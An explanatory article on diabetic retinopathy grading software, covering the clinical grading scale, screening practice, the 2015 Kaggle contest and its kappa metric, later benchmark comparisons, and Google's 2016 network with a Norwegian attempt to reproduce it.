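# Automated grading of diabetic retinopathy from retinal photographs: the 2015 Kaggle challenge and the safety of clinical use

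## The disease, the five-point scale and how screening works

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye services look for it in colour photographs of the retina and grade its severity. Software can now do this grading too, and several companies sell it to clinics. The 88,702 graded photographs released for a 2015 contest on the website Kaggle became a standard test for image classifiers.

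### What diabetes does to the retina

According to the guideline *Diagnostics, treatment and monitoring of diabetic eye disease (Update 2026)*, the small vessels of the retina lose pericytes (cells that support the vessel wall) and leak, and some of them close. Leaking fluid makes the retina swell. Closed capillaries reduce its blood supply, and the eye compensates by growing new vessels, which are weak and bleed easily. People lose sight either from swelling at the centre of the retina or from complications of the new vessels, including retinal detachment and glaucoma (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025, *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*).

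Most of this damage is visible in photographs. Microaneurysms, small bulges in a vessel wall, show up as tiny red dots. Haemorrhages, or bleeds, look like blots and clear slowly when they are deep in the retina, while those nearer the surface spread into flame shapes. Hard exudates are yellowish fatty deposits from leaking vessels, and cotton wool spots are pale, fluffy patches. As the disease advances, veins begin to look like strings of beads and the capillaries become visibly abnormal, which graders call intraretinal microvascular abnormality, or IRMA. New vessels appear as fine, disorderly threads on the optic disc (where the optic nerve enters the eye) or elsewhere on the retina.

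Patients usually notice none of the early signs, and they may not know they have diabetes, which can go undiagnosed for several years. Treatment works best before symptoms start, and Wu, Fernandez-Loaiza and colleagues (2013), in *Classification of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, estimate that proper care can prevent more than 90% of visual loss. These are the reasons for screening, which means inviting large numbers of apparently healthy people for a test. In the UK in 2017, about a third of people with diabetes aged 12 and over had some retinopathy, and 12.3% had a form that threatened sight, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026). Sight loss from the disease has fallen since England began national screening in 2003, though better treatments presumably also helped.

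### The five grades

For research, the reference scale comes from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), a large treatment trial. It has 14 levels. To place an eye on it, a grader scores 21 kinds of lesion in each of seven photographs and a computer program turns the scores into a level, as Yang, Tan and colleagues (2022) recount in *Classification of diabetic retinopathy*. Few doctors used anything so laborious with ordinary patients. In 2002 the American Academy of Ophthalmology therefore held a workshop to agree on something simpler that would still track a patient's risk of getting worse. The outcome was the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale, which Wilkinson, Ferris and colleagues (2003) published in *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales* on behalf of 31 people from 16 countries. Cleland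 (2023) sets out its defining signs in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*:

| Grade | Name | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No signs of retinopathy |
| 1 | Mild | Microaneurysms only |
| 2 | Moderate | Dot or blot haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton wool spots as well, but nothing from grade 3 |
| 3 | Severe | Any of: more than 20 haemorrhages in each of the four quarters of the retina; definite venous beading in two quarters; prominent IRMA in one |
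| 4 | Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye |

Graders know the test for grade 3 as the 4-2-1 rule, after the number of quarters each sign needs.

Most studies, including *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), which was done in Liberia, call an eye "referable" from grade 2 upwards, meaning that the patient should see an eye specialist. The threshold is there because eyes at grade 2 need to be checked again sooner than annual screening allows. The NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme's *Grading definitions for referable disease* lists the follow-up intervals from the ETDRS, which are a year for an eye with microaneurysms alone and four to six months for the next level up, where grade 2 begins. The risk of new vessels within a year is 6.2% at that level, 11.3% at the next and 20.7% at the top of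 grade 2. Wu and colleagues report that patients with type 2 diabetes at grade 3 have a 50% chance of reaching the high-risk form of the disease without laser treatment.

A yearly photograph stops being enough at about grade 2, but the boundary between grades 1 and 2 is less clear than the table suggests. When an eye has no other findings, the grade depends on whether a red spot is a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) found in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* that specialists often disagree about this. The written definitions also differ. A Norwegian pilot study, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI Grading* (2025), allowed dot haemorrhages in grade 1, while Cleland's table puts them in grade 2.

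England's screening programme sets yet another referral threshold and uses its own grades: R0 for no retinopathy, R1 for background disease, R2 for pre-proliferative and R3 for proliferative. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) gives ETDRS equivalents showing that R1 includes the mildest part of international grade 2. A patient with a few haemorrhages could therefore count as referable in Liberia but return to routine screening in London. Two products' results on "referable retinopathy" are directly comparable only if both define the term the same way.

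### A screening visit

In England, staff widen the patient's pupils with drops and take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula (the central part of the retina, used for fine vision) and one on the optic disc. Staff in Scotland take one photograph of each eye and use drops only when small pupils spoil the picture. Up to three human graders later examine each patient's photographs.

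In England, technicians and optometrists grade photographs alongside ophthalmologists after passing a national qualification. The programme's guidance, *The management of grading quality* (Taylor and Widdowson, 2015), requires graders with no other job in eye care to grade at least 1,000 patients' image sets a year to stay in practice. Graders use a form to mark the features they see, and the programme's software works out the grade by rule. If the photograph is too poor to grade, the patient has a slit-lamp examination, in which a clinician looks into the eye through a microscope. Other countries staff grading differently, and some use family doctors.

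Automation is attractive because of the volume of images. England alone has more than 12 million retinal images to grade each year, by Rudnicka and colleagues' count, and around 90% of the workload comes from people at no or low risk.

### Why a flat photograph shows macular oedema poorly

Macular oedema is swelling of the central retina. It can threaten sight at any grade of retinopathy, and Yang and colleagues call it the most common cause of visual impairment from the disease. It is hard to see in an ordinary photograph because a single flat image doesn't show the thickness of the retina. Measuring it properly requires either a pair of photographs that together give a three-dimensional view or optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to build a cross-section of the retina.

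Screening programmes mostly have neither, so graders infer oedema from hard exudates close to the fovea, the centre of the macula, usually within the width of one optic disc. But exudates can outlast the swelling that produced them, so an AAO guideline treats them as a sign of current or previous oedema. Diffuse oedema, in which vessels leak throughout the area, usually produces no hard exudates, as Wu and colleagues point out, so a photograph of such an eye may look normal.

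English graders also know how well the patient reads an eye chart, and they look more closely when vision is poor and there are microaneurysms or haemorrhages near the fovea. Rudnicka and colleagues did not give this information to the software they tested. Some studies count macular oedema as referable disease and others count only the retinopathy grade, which is another reason to read each study's definition.

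### What a convolutional neural network does with an image

Older grading software searched for features that programmers had specified, such as microaneurysms. Nearly all recent systems use a convolutional neural network, which learns what to look for from examples. The network receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel's colour. Its first layer slides many small filters across the grid. Each filter multiplies the pixels under it by a set of weights and adds up the results, producing a map of where a simple pattern occurs, such as an edge or a dark dot. The next layer applies filters to those maps, and after many layers the maps can respond to complicated patterns such as a cluster of haemorrhages. A final stage converts the maps into a score between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. During training, the network scores photographs with known grades, and after each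 batch an algorithm slightly adjusts millions of weights to make the scores more accurate. The size of the input matters because a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less when a photograph is shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. Krause and colleagues estimate that it fills about seven at 779 by 779.

The output is a score, with no list of lesions attached. To turn it into a decision somebody has to choose a threshold.

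### Sensitivity, specificity and the operating point

Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have referable retinopathy. A grader, human or machine, sorts them like this (the counts are invented):

| | Referable retinopathy | No referable retinopathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 180 | 265 |
| Cleared | 15 | 720 | 735 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the grader flags, here 85 out of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that the grader clears, here 720 out of 900, or 80%. *Fundamental principles of an effective diabetic retinopathy screening program* reviews a real comparison in which trained primary care clinicians missed 35 of 344 patients whom an ophthalmologist would have referred, a similar sensitivity of about 90%.

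Two-thirds of the people flagged in the table do not have referable disease, even though the grader correctly clears four in five healthy people. This happens because most of the people screened are healthy, which is also why a small drop in specificity can send an eye hospital more referrals than it can handle.

With software, sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions as the threshold changes. Lowering the threshold flags some of the 15 missed patients, but also some of the 720 who were correctly left unflagged. The threshold in use is called the operating point. Krause and colleagues set theirs to catch as much disease as possible. As expected, when their network differed from the specialists' consensus by two or more grades, it usually graded too high (53 times, against 3 times too low).

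To describe a system without committing to one threshold, researchers often plot sensitivity against the false positive rate (100% minus specificity) at every possible threshold and report the area under the curve, the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A good screening tool needs a high AUC, but a high AUC shows little about safety, because in practice the system is used at a single threshold, its operating point. Macdonald and colleagues want decisions about adoption to be based on accuracy at that point.

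England's standard for its human graders is sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 80% for referable disease. The grader in the table, at exactly 85% and 80%, would fall just short. Graders take regular online tests, covering at least 200 image sets a year. According to Taylor and Widdowson, a grader with sensitivity of 85% or less gets an amber flag and extra support, and one at 80% or less gets a red flag and stops working unsupervised. Low specificity brings only an amber flag, so the programme treats missed disease as the worse mistake.

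This standard, though, was set by looking at 140,000 tests from 1,200 graders and finding where the outliers began. It therefore reflects how well working graders do on a test, not how much missed disease is tolerable. The planned test sets were also rich in disease, with 40% of cases referable. Rudnicka and colleagues note that there is no separate standard for proliferative disease, where missing a patient does the most harm.

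### Deferral and referral

Deferral means a system passes an image to a human grader instead of deciding. Referral means a patient goes to an eye specialist. Many machine learning papers and some medical ones use "referral" for both. For example, one sentence in the UK National Screening Committee's review describes both people "referred to secondary grading" and people referred to a follow-up eye examination.

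A deferred image takes a few minutes of a grader's time, and the patient may never hear of it. A referral sends the patient to a clinic, often anxious and perhaps losing a day's pay, and lengthens the queue for everybody else. False alarms also matter less when a person checks the photographs that software flags, because that person can overturn the mistake. Macdonald and colleagues therefore regard high specificity as less crucial for software used this way, though they caution that a grader who already knows the software's answer may lean towards it. If the software refers patients straight to a specialist, every false alarm leads to an appointment.

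## The 2015 Kaggle contest

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests, ran the Diabetic Retinopathy Detection contest from February to 27 July 2015. The California HealthCare Foundation paid for it, and EyePACS, a US retinal screening network, supplied the photographs. According to *deepsense.io's team among finalists in diabetic retinopathy detection competition*, 661 teams took part. The sixth-placed team's account, *Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy with deep learning*, puts the prize money at $100,000. Ben Graham, a statistician at the University of Warwick, won and described his method in the *Kaggle Diabetic Retinopathy Detection competition report* (2015).

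Jorge Cuadros, the head of EyePACS, told the broadcaster KQED that summer that he hoped the contest would lead to software that could sort photographs so that graders reached the patients at most risk first, and prompt photographers to retake bad pictures on the spot. In places where almost nobody with diabetes has an eye examination, he hoped a clinic might one day need only the software and a cheap camera. This last use needs a much safer system than the first two because no person would grade the photographs.

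### The photographs and their grades

Contestants received 35,126 graded photographs for training and 53,576 ungraded photographs whose grades they had to predict. Every patient contributed one photograph of each eye, so the whole set covers about 44,000 people.

The organisers' description, preserved in Academic Torrents' *Kaggle Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Training Dataset (DRD)* (2019), warns that the pictures came from different models and types of camera. Some show the retina as it lies in the eye, and others show it inverted, as a doctor sees it through a hand-held lens. A viewer has to tell which from a notch at the edge of the picture or from the height of the macula relative to the optic disc. Some pictures are out of focus, too dark or too bright. The organisers wanted software that could cope with these variations, and they warned contestants to expect noise in the grades as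 well.

The grades came from a clinician who rated each photograph from 0 to 4. KQED wrote of "one or more" experts, but the organisers' page mentions only one. A system's score in the contest therefore measures how well it agrees with a single person, who may be wrong. The training photographs had these grades:

| Grade | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | 25,810 | 73.5% |
| 1, mild | 2,443 | 7.0% |
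| 2, moderate | 5,292 | 15.1% |
| 3, severe | 873 | 2.5% |
| 4, proliferative | 708 | 2.0% |

Just under a fifth of the eyes are referable (grade 2 or higher), and fewer than one in twenty have either of the two grades that most threaten sight. A network trained on this mix has so few severe eyes to learn from that it can score fairly well without detecting them. In YerevaNN's *Diabetic retinopathy detection contest. What we did wrong*, one student team reports that its first network graded nearly every eye 0 or 2, more or less at random.

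The usual remedy was to show the network the rare grades more often. Antony and Brüggemann, who came second as team o_O, describe how they did this in *Kaggle Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2015). At the start of training they drew each grade 4 eye about 36 times as often as each healthy one, so that all five grades appeared equally often. They then gradually lowered the ratio towards two.

While the contest ran, Kaggle scored each submission on 20% of the test photographs and showed the result on a public leaderboard. It kept the scores on the other 80% private until the end and used them for the final ranking. Teams could submit five sets of predictions a day, so they could end up tuning their systems to the public photographs. Graham found that the top 50 teams on the public leaderboard scored less than 0.01 lower on the private photographs, and the drop was fairly similar across teams,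 which suggests that they hadn't gained much from such tuning.

### The score, and what it encourages

Kaggle scored the contest by quadratic weighted kappa, which measures how closely two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. Let O(i, j) be the number of eyes to which the clinician gave grade i and the system gave grade j. Let E(i, j) be the number that would fall in the same cell if the system handed out its grades at random, using each one as often as it actually did. Then

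κ = 1 − [ Σ (i − j)² O(i, j) ] / [ Σ (i − j)² E(i, j) ]

where both sums run over all 25 pairs of grades. The numerator is the system's total squared error and the denominator is the error of the random guesser. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random guessing gives about 0. Because of the square, calling a healthy eye grade 4 costs 16 times as much as calling it grade 1.

Kappa differs from the percentage of photographs graded correctly. A system that called every eye healthy would match the clinician on 73.5% of the training photographs and still score 0, because its error would be the same as the random guesser's. Some press coverage may have confused the two. Review Education Group's *AI detects retinopathy in diabetics* reported that Graham's system agreed with a doctor 85% of the time, against 84% for two doctors. The 85% looks a lot like his kappa of 0.85 turned into a percentage. KQED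 put the software's advantage over a second doctor at roughly 10%, which contradicts the first report.

The squared error also affects which grade a system should answer when it is unsure. Suppose a network looks at an eye and gives it a probability of 0.6 of being grade 0, 0.1 of being grade 1 and 0.3 of being grade 2 (the numbers are invented). The expected squared error of each answer is:

| Answer | Expected squared error |
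|---|---|
| Grade 0 | 0.1 × 1² + 0.3 × 2² = 1.3 |
| Grade 1 | 0.6 × 1² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.9 |
| Grade 2 | 0.6 × 2² + 0.1 × 1² = 2.5 |

The best answer is grade 1, the least likely of the three, because it is never more than one step from the truth. But referral starts at grade 2, so a patient graded 1 would be sent home despite a 30% chance of needing a specialist. Choosing the most likely grade, 0, would have the same result. The decision to refer depends on how much worse it is to miss disease than to refer a patient needlessly. With these probabilities, referral is the better choice if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad (0.7 divided by 0.3). A screening programme would presumably set the ratio higher.

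Kappa does not account for the clinical consequences of an error. It gives the same penalty of 1 for calling a grade 2 eye grade 1 as for calling a grade 4 eye grade 3, even though the first patient goes home and the second still sees a specialist, perhaps less urgently.

In practice the leading contestants reduced the probabilities to an average grade, 0.7 in the example, and then chose cut-offs for turning averages into whole grades. Graham's report describes the same hedging towards the middle. His cut-offs were 0.57, 1.37, 2.30 and 3.12, so an average below 0.57 became grade 0, one between 0.57 and 1.37 became grade 1, and so on. His rule also gives the example eye grade 1.

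Three of Graham's four cut-offs are lower than the 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 that ordinary rounding would use. This is probably because kappa's denominator grows when a system spreads its grades more widely over the scale, so a system scores better if it grades sick-looking eyes slightly higher. The lower cut-offs also benefit patients, since an eye with an average of 1.4 now gets a referral. But Graham chose 1.37 to win a contest on agreement. Someone choosing a cut-off for a clinic would start from the number of referable eyes the clinic can accept missing, and might choose a quite different value.

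A grading system's kappa can rise even as it misses more disease. Uddin, Farhan and colleagues (2026), in *HierarchiRetina*, built a system in which one network clears the eyes it classifies as healthy and passes the rest to a second network for grading. They tested it on 58,689 photographs, 91% of them from the contest's test set. When they set the first network to pass on fewer eyes, kappa rose from 0.804 to 0.825. But the number of diseased eyes it wrongly cleared also rose, from 2,459 to 3,779, and sensitivity for referable eyes fell from 83.2% to 79.5% (they counted ungradable photographs as referable). Kappa improved because the second network couldn't grade an eye as healthy, so each of the many healthy eyes that reached it got a wrong grade. Uddin and colleagues kept the setting with the lower kappa.

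### How the winning entry worked

Graham's final kappa was 0.84958. He began by making the photographs look more alike. A program resized each picture so that the retina's radius was 300 pixels, or 500 for a larger version. It then subtracted the average colour of the surrounding area from each pixel, multiplied the difference by four and added the result to a medium grey. This turned evenly coloured areas grey, including those left dim by a weak flash, while small haemorrhages showed up as dark specks. Finally, the program trimmed the outer tenth of the circle, where the sudden change from retina to black background produces false edges.

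He then trained three convolutional networks, with 2.7, 6.1 and 3.0 million weights. The first two used fractional max-pooling, which shrinks the feature maps between layers by less than the usual factor of two (1.8 in the smallest network and 1.5 in the largest) and so allows more layers before detail is lost. The third followed a design by Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman and used larger input images. During training he rotated each photograph by a random angle, skewed it slightly and resized it by up to 10%, so that the networks rarely trained on the same image twice. Each network produced a probability for each of the five grades. For every test photograph, Graham averaged these probabilities over the three networks and several random rotations.

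On the 1,000 photographs he had set aside for checking, averaging three networks did only marginally better than using one. He hoped to replace the three with a single network after the contest.

The last stage was a random forest, a model that averages the answers of many decision trees. Its inputs were the five probabilities for the eye, the five for the same patient's other eye, the original image size, and the amount of variation in pixel values before and after the colour correction. It returned a score between 0 and 4, and Graham applied his cut-offs to that score.

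He called this use of a random forest "potentially dangerous" because he had trained it on the same photographs as the networks. A network's probabilities tend to be better for photographs it was trained on than for new ones, so the forest may learn to rely on them too much. He saw little sign of this problem. He also thought the forest was probably overkill, since a simple linear regression on the probabilities, with no information about the other eye or the image size, seemed to work well too. He reprinted the part of his software's licence that disclaims all warranty, as a caution to anyone thinking of running it on phone photographs of their own eyes.

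### The second and fifth places

Antony and Brüggemann scored a kappa of 0.845, within 0.005 of Graham, with a method that was simpler in several ways. They did not correct the images' colour. They trained their networks to predict one number for each eye by minimising its squared difference from the clinician's grade, which is close to what kappa measures. They converted the networks' scores to grades using the ordinary cut-offs of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

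They found that resolution mattered a lot. On photographs held back from training, their networks scored 0.70 with pictures 256 pixels across, 0.80 with 512 pixels and 0.81 with 768. One would expect this if the networks were detecting microaneurysms.

Combining information from a patient's two eyes also improved grading. One team's private leaderboard score rose from 0.824 to 0.845 when it fed the features of both eyes to a small extra network. That was about four times the gain from combining several models (0.840 to 0.845). Using both eyes helps because their grades are usually similar. The sixth-placed team noticed that the grades were the same in 87.2% of the training pairs and differed by at most one in 95.7%.

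That team gave two possible reasons why a patient's two eyes tend to receive similar grades. Both retinas have been exposed to diabetes for the same length of time, so they should deteriorate at a similar pace. A clinician who has just graded one eye might also lean towards the same grade for the other. If the first reason accounts for most of the agreement, looking at both eyes is good medicine that any clinic could practise. If the second plays a large part, some of the gain from using both eyes came from predicting graders' habits, which doesn't help patients. The contest results can't be used to separate the two reasons, because the test grades came from the same process as the training grades.

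*Detecting diabetic retinopathy in eye images* (De Fauw, 2015) describes the fifth-place entry, a network that combined the two eyes internally instead of using a separate model. De Fauw began with images 120 pixels across and a kappa of about 0.70, but moved to 512 pixels because microaneurysms would be practically invisible at the smaller size. He trained on a mixture of an ordinary classification error and a smoothed version of kappa. Near the end he added test photographs to the training set, using his best models' predictions in place of the missing grades.

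In one of De Fauw's better models, 30–40% of the penalty came from calling an eye healthy when the clinician had graded it 2. This mistake accounts for so much of the penalty because kappa penalizes it four times as much as calling a grade 1 eye healthy, and because there are more than three times as many grade 2 eyes as grade 3 and 4 eyes combined. He at first hoped to gain a lot by fixing these cases, but then doubted he could, because some of the clinician's grades looked very questionable to him. He added that he isn't a doctor, and wished that other human experts had graded the photographs too.

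The largest error, calling grade 2 eyes healthy, is also about the worst one for patients. Confusing grades 3 and 4 delays a patient who is already on the way to a specialist, but a grade 2 eye called healthy goes back to routine screening when it should be checked sooner. Not all of these errors would cause a missed referral, because clinics refer patients rather than single eyes, and the other eye may have been flagged. The contest scored each eye separately, so its results don't show how many patients a winning system would have missed.

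### Image size and camera marks as clues

Graham and De Fauw both gave their systems the dimensions of the original image file. These dimensions depend on the camera and its settings and contain no information about the retina, so they can help predict the grade only if some cameras happened to photograph sicker patients than others did, for example because one model was common in a clinic with many patients with long-standing diabetes.

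A system that relies on such a pattern can fail without warning. If the clinic buys a new camera, a patient's grade may change even though the eye has not. The contest could not detect this because its training and test photographs came from the same mixture of cameras, so a shortcut that worked on one set also worked on the other. YerevaNN gives a made-up example in which grade 2 eyes happen to be more common among the dark photographs, and a network may start grading any dark picture as 2. They suggest keeping some photographs aside and checking whether performance drops on them. This catches a network that has memorised its training pictures, but not one that relies on a pattern running through the whole collection. Only photographs from somewhere else can expose such a pattern.

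Nobody measured how much the image size helped. De Fauw wrote that he never tried taking it out, and Graham's remark about linear regression suggests that he could have done nearly as well without it. Antony and Brüggemann cropped away the background, resized every image to the same square, gave their system no file dimensions and still came second, so the size probably didn't decide the contest. Leaving it out doesn't remove all information about the camera, though, because a resized photograph still has traces of it in its colour, sharpness and edges. Graham's colour correction and trimming removed some of these traces but presumably not all.

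Marks on the camera cause errors more directly. De Fauw noticed tiny black dots in many photographs that were about the size of a microaneurysm and very hard to distinguish from one. He could recognize them as camera marks because they appeared in the pictures of both eyes. He doubted that his network could make this comparison, because it combined information from the two eyes only in its last layers, after most of the information about position had been lost. He tried combining it earlier, but that didn't help much, and he ran out of time.

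YerevaNN's team had a worse version of the same problem. Their first method used an edge-detecting filter to bring out bleeding in the photographs, but the filter also made dirt on the lens look like blood. As a result, almost all their models gave grade 4 to two healthy eyes. In a clinic, one dirty lens could cause the same error for every patient until somebody cleaned it.

### What researchers did with the images afterwards

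Researchers continued to use the contest's images widely. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, distributes them in three parts of 35,126, 10,906 and 42,670 photographs. The first part is the contest's training set, and the sizes of the other two match the public and private portions of its test set, so researchers can tune a system on one and report its score on the other. One version has Graham's resizing and trimming already applied, so later experiments have used part of the winner's method, perhaps without their designers having read his report.

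Developers also use public photographs to train retinal foundation models. These large networks learn from huge numbers of images, mostly without grades, so that others can adapt them to a particular task with far fewer graded examples. According to *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), the first was RETFound, which learned by filling in hidden parts of retinal images. *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that RETFound's developers trained it on 904,170 photographs from hospitals. The same study describes FLAIR, which learned to match 288,307 publicly available photographs with written descriptions.

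Reuse of this kind can make a test set unreliable. If a foundation model was trained on the contest's test photographs, even without their grades, its score on them doesn't show how well it would grade new photographs.

### Scores since 2015

Very few later results are directly comparable with Graham's 0.84958. Islam, Hasan and Abdullah (2018) reported one in *Deep Learning based Early Detection and Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy*. They trained on the contest's training photographs, using Graham's colour correction and the second-placed team's method of combining both eyes. They submitted their predictions to Kaggle and scored 0.851, about 0.001 higher than Graham had three years earlier.

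The table compares this with results from 2026. APTOS is a set of 3,662 photographs from an Indian eye hospital, and DDR is a Chinese set.

| System | Training photographs | Test photographs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham, 2015 | Contest | Contest | 0.850 |
| Antony and Brüggemann, 2015 | Contest | Contest | 0.845 |
| Islam and colleagues, 2018 | Contest | Contest | 0.851 |
| Uddin and colleagues, 2026 | Six sets pooled | Contest | 0.785 |
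| Uddin and colleagues, 2026 | Six sets pooled | DDR | 0.878 |
| Uddin and colleagues, 2026 | Six sets pooled | APTOS | 0.925 |

The score in the fourth row isn't directly comparable with the 2015 scores, so it doesn't show a decline. Uddin and colleagues graded each photograph alone, while the contestants used both eyes, which raised the second-placed team's score by about 0.02. Uddin and colleagues also set their first network's threshold to limit missed disease, and their second network couldn't grade an eye as healthy. They trained on photographs from six sources, whose graders may have applied the scale differently, whereas the contestants tuned their systems for kappa on one collection.

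The last three rows make a more useful comparison because they show the same system, whose kappa varies by 0.14 depending on the photographs. A high score on APTOS is therefore weak evidence of a better system. In *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading*, Manisa, Priya and Hossain (2026) reached an average of 0.902 on APTOS with a network of only 1.5 million weights and pictures 224 pixels across. Graham's smallest network was larger and used far more detailed pictures.

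A second problem with their result is that they used an existing split of the APTOS images, and as far as they know, its creator never documented the method. APTOS has no patient identifiers, so they couldn't check whether photographs of the same patient ended up in both the training and test sets. Such an overlap can badly inflate a score. During the contest, YerevaNN's team made rotated copies of their photographs before splitting the collection, which put versions of the same picture on both sides of the split. Their network scored 0.55 on their own check and 0.23 on Kaggle's test set. Anyone who makes a new split of the contest's photographs has to keep each patient's two eyes together, since they usually have the same grade.

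Scores can be hard to compare even when studies use the same test set. Published kappas on DDR's gradable test images range from 0.855 to 0.904. Uddin and colleagues got 0.851 or 0.892 depending on how they counted 81 gradable photographs that their system had called ungradable. Some tables also mix results from different experiments. *Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a model trained on DDR and then tested on EyePACS photographs, where it beat the runner-up's kappa by 5.53%. In the main comparison, on DDR, its developers copied the scores of any rival without public code from its original paper. Such a ranking can show which model did better under one team's conditions, but its scores can't be compared directly with those from the contest.

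Comparisons that include general-purpose models mostly use a different measure altogether. Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, tested many kinds of model on ten retinal datasets, none of them the contest's. They asked for a yes or no on referable disease, which in their definition includes suspected macular oedema, and reported AUC. These were the averages:

| Kind of model | AUC for referable disease |
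|---|---|
| General image networks, such as DINOv3 | 0.850 |
| Retinal foundation models, such as RETFound | 0.697 |
| General multimodal language models, such as Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL | 0.651 |
| Medical multimodal language models (versions of MedGemma) | 0.844 |

For the first two rows, Restrepo and colleagues froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its output. The language models answered from a prompt, with no further training. The retinal models did worse than general models trained on ordinary pictures. In the most detailed comparison, which covered all tasks, the gap was widest on photographs taken with mobile phones. Training on huge numbers of retinal images evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will work well with an unfamiliar camera.

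The 0.651 for general language models is poor, given that chance is 0.5. But these models had freely downloadable weights, and the benchmark left out the stronger commercial ones, so the figure is a weak guide to what the best systems could do in late 2026. It also can't be converted into a kappa. *Simulating Clinical AI Assistance using Multimodal LLMs* (2025) has the same limitation. Its prompt asked for a referral decision and a severity score from 0 to 100, and turning these into a five-point grade would require choosing cut-offs, as Graham had to.

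## Google's 2016 result and the failed attempt to reproduce it

While the Kaggle contestants were training their networks on one clinician's grades, Google was paying doctors to grade a larger collection of photographs several times each. Google's network, described in the medical journal JAMA in November 2016, had an AUC of 0.99 for referable disease on two test sets. Its successors were later used in clinics in Thailand and India. Three researchers at the Arctic University of Norway tried to rebuild the 2016 network from public photographs and reached AUCs of 0.95 on one test set and 0.85 on the other.

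### How Google built its system

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) used 128,175 photographs from EyePACS and three Indian eye hospitals. Between May and December 2015, 54 US-licensed ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded them, giving each photograph three to seven grades. One grader assessed 20 photographs and another 62,508. The researchers deliberately included extra diseased eyes, so about 28% of the photographs were referable, compared with 8% in a random sample from EyePACS.

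An eye counted as referable if it had retinopathy of grade 2 or worse, macular oedema (inferred from hard exudates within one disc diameter of the macula), or both.

The network, Inception-v3, is a general image classifier with 22 million weights. Gulshan and colleagues began with weights from a version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures of ordinary objects. The network predicted four things from each photograph, which was shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels: whether the eye was at grade 2 or worse, whether it was at grade 3 or worse, whether it had macular oedema, and whether the photograph was gradable. The researchers used four-fifths of the photographs to adjust the weights and the rest, the tuning set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They trained ten networks and averaged their predictions.

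One test set, EyePACS-1, had 9,963 photographs of 4,997 patients, taken at screening sites between May and October 2015. Eight ophthalmologists graded all of them. The other, Messidor-2, is a public set of 1,748 photographs of 874 patients from three French hospitals, all taken with the same model of camera. Seven ophthalmologists graded these. A photograph counted as referable if at least half of its graders judged it referable.

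The researchers chose two operating points on the development photographs. The high-specificity point matched the ophthalmologists' specificity of about 98%, and the high-sensitivity point aimed to catch 97% of referable eyes, as a screening tool should. On EyePACS-1, the algorithm missed 66 of 683 referable photographs at the high-specificity point and wrongly flagged 150 of the 8,105 others. At the high-sensitivity point, it missed about 17 and wrongly flagged about 535, calculated from the published percentages. Moving to the high-sensitivity point therefore added about eight false alarms for each extra referable photograph caught.

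Older software had done much worse on Messidor-2. Gulshan and colleagues cite one system with a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 59.4%. Their own system had almost the same sensitivity, 96.1%, but a specificity of 93.9%.

Two features of the test made it easier than clinical work. The main results leave out ungradable photographs, of which EyePACS-1 had 1,158 and Messidor-2 had three. When the researchers counted these as referable, the AUC on EyePACS-1 fell to 0.974, and specificity at the high-sensitivity point fell to 84.0%. The test graders were also the most self-consistent of the doctors who had graded the training photographs, so the network may have learned their habits as well as their skill. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledged this and called for a test against experts who had played no part in development.

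### The attempt to rebuild it

Google had not released its program or its training photographs. Voets, Møllersen and Bongo tried to follow the published method on the Kaggle images, and described the attempt in a preprint, *Replication study* (2018), and in the version published in PLOS ONE, *Reproduction study using public data* (2019). They selected 57,146 photographs for training and tuning and 8,790 for testing, with the same proportions of referable eyes as in Google's sets. Most of the photographs they left out were of healthy eyes. They also tested on Messidor-2.

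The Norwegian team kept what it could of the original method: the same network design, ImageNet starting weights, 299-pixel images, an 80/20 split between training and tuning, and averaged predictions from ten networks. But the JAMA paper didn't give the hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as how far the weights move at each step. Krause and colleagues, who included several of the Google researchers, published many of them in 2017, and the Norwegian team retrained all its networks with those settings.

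Some choices still had to be guesses. One was how to rescale the pixel values before the network sees them. Voets and colleagues tried three ways in the preprint:

| Pixel values | AUC, Kaggle images | AUC, Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled to run from −1 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Mean subtracted, then divided by the standard deviation | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

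An easily overlooked detail changed the AUC on the Kaggle images by 0.08, twice the amount by which the published reproduction fell short on those images.

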